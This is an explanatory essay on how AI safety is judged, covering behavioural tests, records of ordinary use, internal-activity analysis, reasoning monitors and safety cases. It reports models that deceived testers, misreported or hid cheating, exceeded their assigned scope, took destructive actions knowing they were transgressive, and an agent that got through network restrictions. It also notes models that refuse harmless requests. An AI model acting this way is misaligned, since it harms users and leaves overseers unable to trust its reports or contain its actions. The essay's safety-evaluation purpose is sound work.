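OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but shelved the release in late September because of internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, didn't always describe its actions accurately, and tended to go beyond its assigned tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

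GPT-6.1 Astra's test failure is the best recent evidence that behavioural tests work. The model was more capable than one that often recognised tests, so it could presumably recognise many too, yet it failed badly enough that OpenAI did not release it. Whatever ability it had to recognise tests did not reliably make it behave well. OpenAI also had strong commercial reasons to want the model to pass, so the company is unlikely to have exaggerated its faults.

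The tests also revealed a difficulty unrelated to awareness. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at avoiding "laziness", or stopping before it has finished a task. Jain said that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. A model that gave up at the first obstacle would never exceed its scope, but it would not be useful. Desai and colleagues similarly found that models better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at accepting harmless ones. A tester who measures only restraint may therefore give the best score to the model that gives up or refuses most readily.

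The next version will be harder to judge. OpenAI plans to find the causes of the problems and keep refining the model. If it trains the model until the same tests stop finding faults, a pass will be weaker evidence of safety than it would have been in September. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design* classes this as a form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing for a safety benchmark can mean that passing it no longer indicates safety. A developer can reduce the problem by writing new tests after training, and OpenAI now identifies which of Astra's tests it wrote after training.

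### Records of ordinary use

Records of what a model does for real customers avoid the most obvious problem with tests, which is that the model may recognise the tester. They also include events too rare for a test to catch. If a model does something seriously wrong once in 100,000 tasks, a test with 1,000 tasks has about a 1 percent chance of containing even one case, while a million records would contain about ten.

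Somebody still has to find the ten, which is harder when a model misreports its own actions. Models that cheat in tests often don't admit it. OpenAI has been reviewing what its newer models did during testing and, according to Rai, said it could discover further incidents. If bad behaviour can go unnoticed for a while in a laboratory's own tests, it can surely go unnoticed among millions of customers' conversations.

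The records also can't inform the decision to release a model, because they exist only once people are using it. They help predict its later behaviour only if it is used in similar conditions. If an agent has only answered emails, a year of good behaviour doesn't show what it would do with access to a hospital's computers.

### Evidence from inside the model

Studying a model's internal workings can sometimes distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Anthropic's analysis of its internal activity indicates that the model was aware that these actions were transgressive as it took them. Someone who saw only the actions might have thought they were mistakes.

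That conclusion depends on Anthropic having correctly identified what the internal activity represents. Researchers usually learn to read such signals from labelled examples, as Heidari and colleagues did with their prompts about users and evaluators, and then check their readings against more labelled examples. This check is itself a fixed test with an answer key. The signals may be harder for a model to fake than good behaviour, but researchers still have to validate them like any other measurement.

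A model's written reasoning is easier to read, but it leaves things out. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, another LessWrong post, argues that the system card states some conclusions more confidently than its methods justify, partly because a monitor that reads written reasoning can't catch what the model never wrote. The post adds that the AI systems judging the results were largely from the model's own family, so they may agree with one another because they share its assumptions. It doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

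Written reasoning is a worse source of evidence for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI acknowledges that the newer model's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor. Forkast reports that OpenAI also found that monitoring a model's actions alone worked better for Astra than for Sol. Monitoring actions helps to catch bad ones as they happen, but the tester is then back to judging by behaviour.

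### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways, and in September 2026 OpenAI proposed them for AI. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues had suggested that a developer could argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent it from causing one, or that it can be trusted despite being able to do harm. They also considered relying on the advice of other AI systems that had already earned trust.

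For example, a developer might claim that an agent won't attack computers outside its assignment. It could support this with three narrower claims: the agent keeps to its scope in tests, it behaves the same way outside them, and network restrictions would stop it if it tried to leave. Critics can then challenge each claim separately. Test scores support only the first. The second needs evidence such as Anthropic's suppression experiment or a long record of ordinary use. The third can fail, as it did in September when one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in the company's network restrictions and OpenAI stopped the training run.

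A safety case also depends on the assumption that its parts don't fail together. Suppose the agent has a 5 percent chance of trying to escape during a year, and the restrictions have a 10 percent chance of failing when an agent tries. Multiplying the two gives a 0.5 percent chance of an escape. But if the 10 percent comes from trials with less capable agents, it may be far too low for this one. If this agent can find almost any gap in the restrictions, the chance of an escape is close to 5 percent. The developer would have to go back to its capability evaluations to find out how good the agent is at finding gaps.
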